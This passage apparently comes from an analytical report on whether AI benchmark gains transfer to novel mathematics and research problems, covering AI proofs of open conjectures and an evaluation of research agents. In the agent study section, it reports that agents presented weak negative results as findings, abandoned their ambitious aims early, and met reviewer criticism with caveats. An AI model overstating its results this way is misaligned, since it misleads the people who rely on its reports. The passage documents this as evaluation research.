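The model's proof combines induction with counting something in two ways, both among the first techniques that students of the subject learn. Nobody had combined them like this in more than 60 years, although the conjecture was famous and many people had proved special cases. Mathematicians who knew the same tools had failed to prove the full conjecture, which is a reason not to dismiss the proof as only a recombination of familiar tools.

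A close precedent may also exist in literature that nobody has checked. Adamczewski and Bloom admit that a small tweak that everyone missed may solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. They say it will take a while to understand how the proof for problem 571, which Bloom considers the hardest of the five, relates to earlier work.

### What the mathematical results say about transfer

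In mathematics, the evidence is now mostly against the claim that benchmark gains don't transfer to novel problems. Scores on unpublished Tier 4 problems rose from about 5% to nearly 100% in 14 months. Public models solved two of First Proof's ten problems in February 2026, and four systems together solved seven of a new set of ten in June. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two sets differ in difficulty and the later systems used much more computation. The newest of the five models tested on the Erdős conjectures solved two that no one had solved before, and further attempts and other systems solved more.

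Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 but only 3% on the Erdős conjectures. We can infer little about the effect of familiarity from this gap, because human mathematicians had solved none of the 68 conjectures as of August 2026. Failing to solve problems this hard is very weak evidence that a model can't go beyond its training data, although solving them is strong evidence that it can.

A more serious objection is that mathematics may be a special case. Developers can check answers and Lean proofs automatically, which lets them train a model on enormous numbers of problems. The ability to prove new theorems could come from that training and not extend to other fields. The best test is to give models unpublished questions from a field where no program can check the answers.

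### Research questions without a checkable answer

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with full access to the web. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agent wrote as they would a conference submission.

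The agents did all the engineering without help, and the authors firmly rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Originality was one paper's highest score and tied for the other's highest. The agents proposed research directions much like the authors' own, then tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

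These failures seem to come from poor judgement about when a result is good enough and when to start again, rather than from an unfamiliar topic. Machine learning is one of the best-covered subjects in any training set, and the agents understood the questions. Published papers contain little about this kind of judgement, since authors rarely describe the approaches they abandoned. A useful control would be to give agents a question whose answer is already public. If their papers were just as poor, novelty wouldn't be the cause.

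The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Conference reviews are also noisy; in an experiment at NeurIPS, two committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers. But both reviewers were confident, and their scores were so low that a different verdict is unlikely. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness produced nearly all the same failures. The sample is only two papers, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the work with newer models.

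### Few items, slow grading and single use

All these designs produce small tests. If a system solves seven problems out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on such problems runs from about 35% to 93%, and First Proof needed about 30 experts to get a result that precise. Each new system requires another round of refereeing. Computing costs for the four systems totaled about $9,100, of which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro accounted for $117.

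Grading with Lean costs almost nothing, but the attempts are expensive. Epoch AI's main run with Astra cost roughly $20,000, and reaching five solutions cost more than $220,000. Few outsiders can afford to repeat the test often enough to measure how much luck affects the results.

The problems also become less useful as tests once their solutions are public. The organisers of First Proof publish the solutions after each round, and the next generation of models may train on them. Epoch AI plans to drop Erdős conjectures that were solved before a model's training cutoff. With 17 of the 68 already solved, a later model would be tested on 51. The remaining conjectures will be the hardest, so a better model could score lower than its predecessor. A fair comparison would have to use the same remaining conjectures for both models, and the older model has by definition failed all of those.
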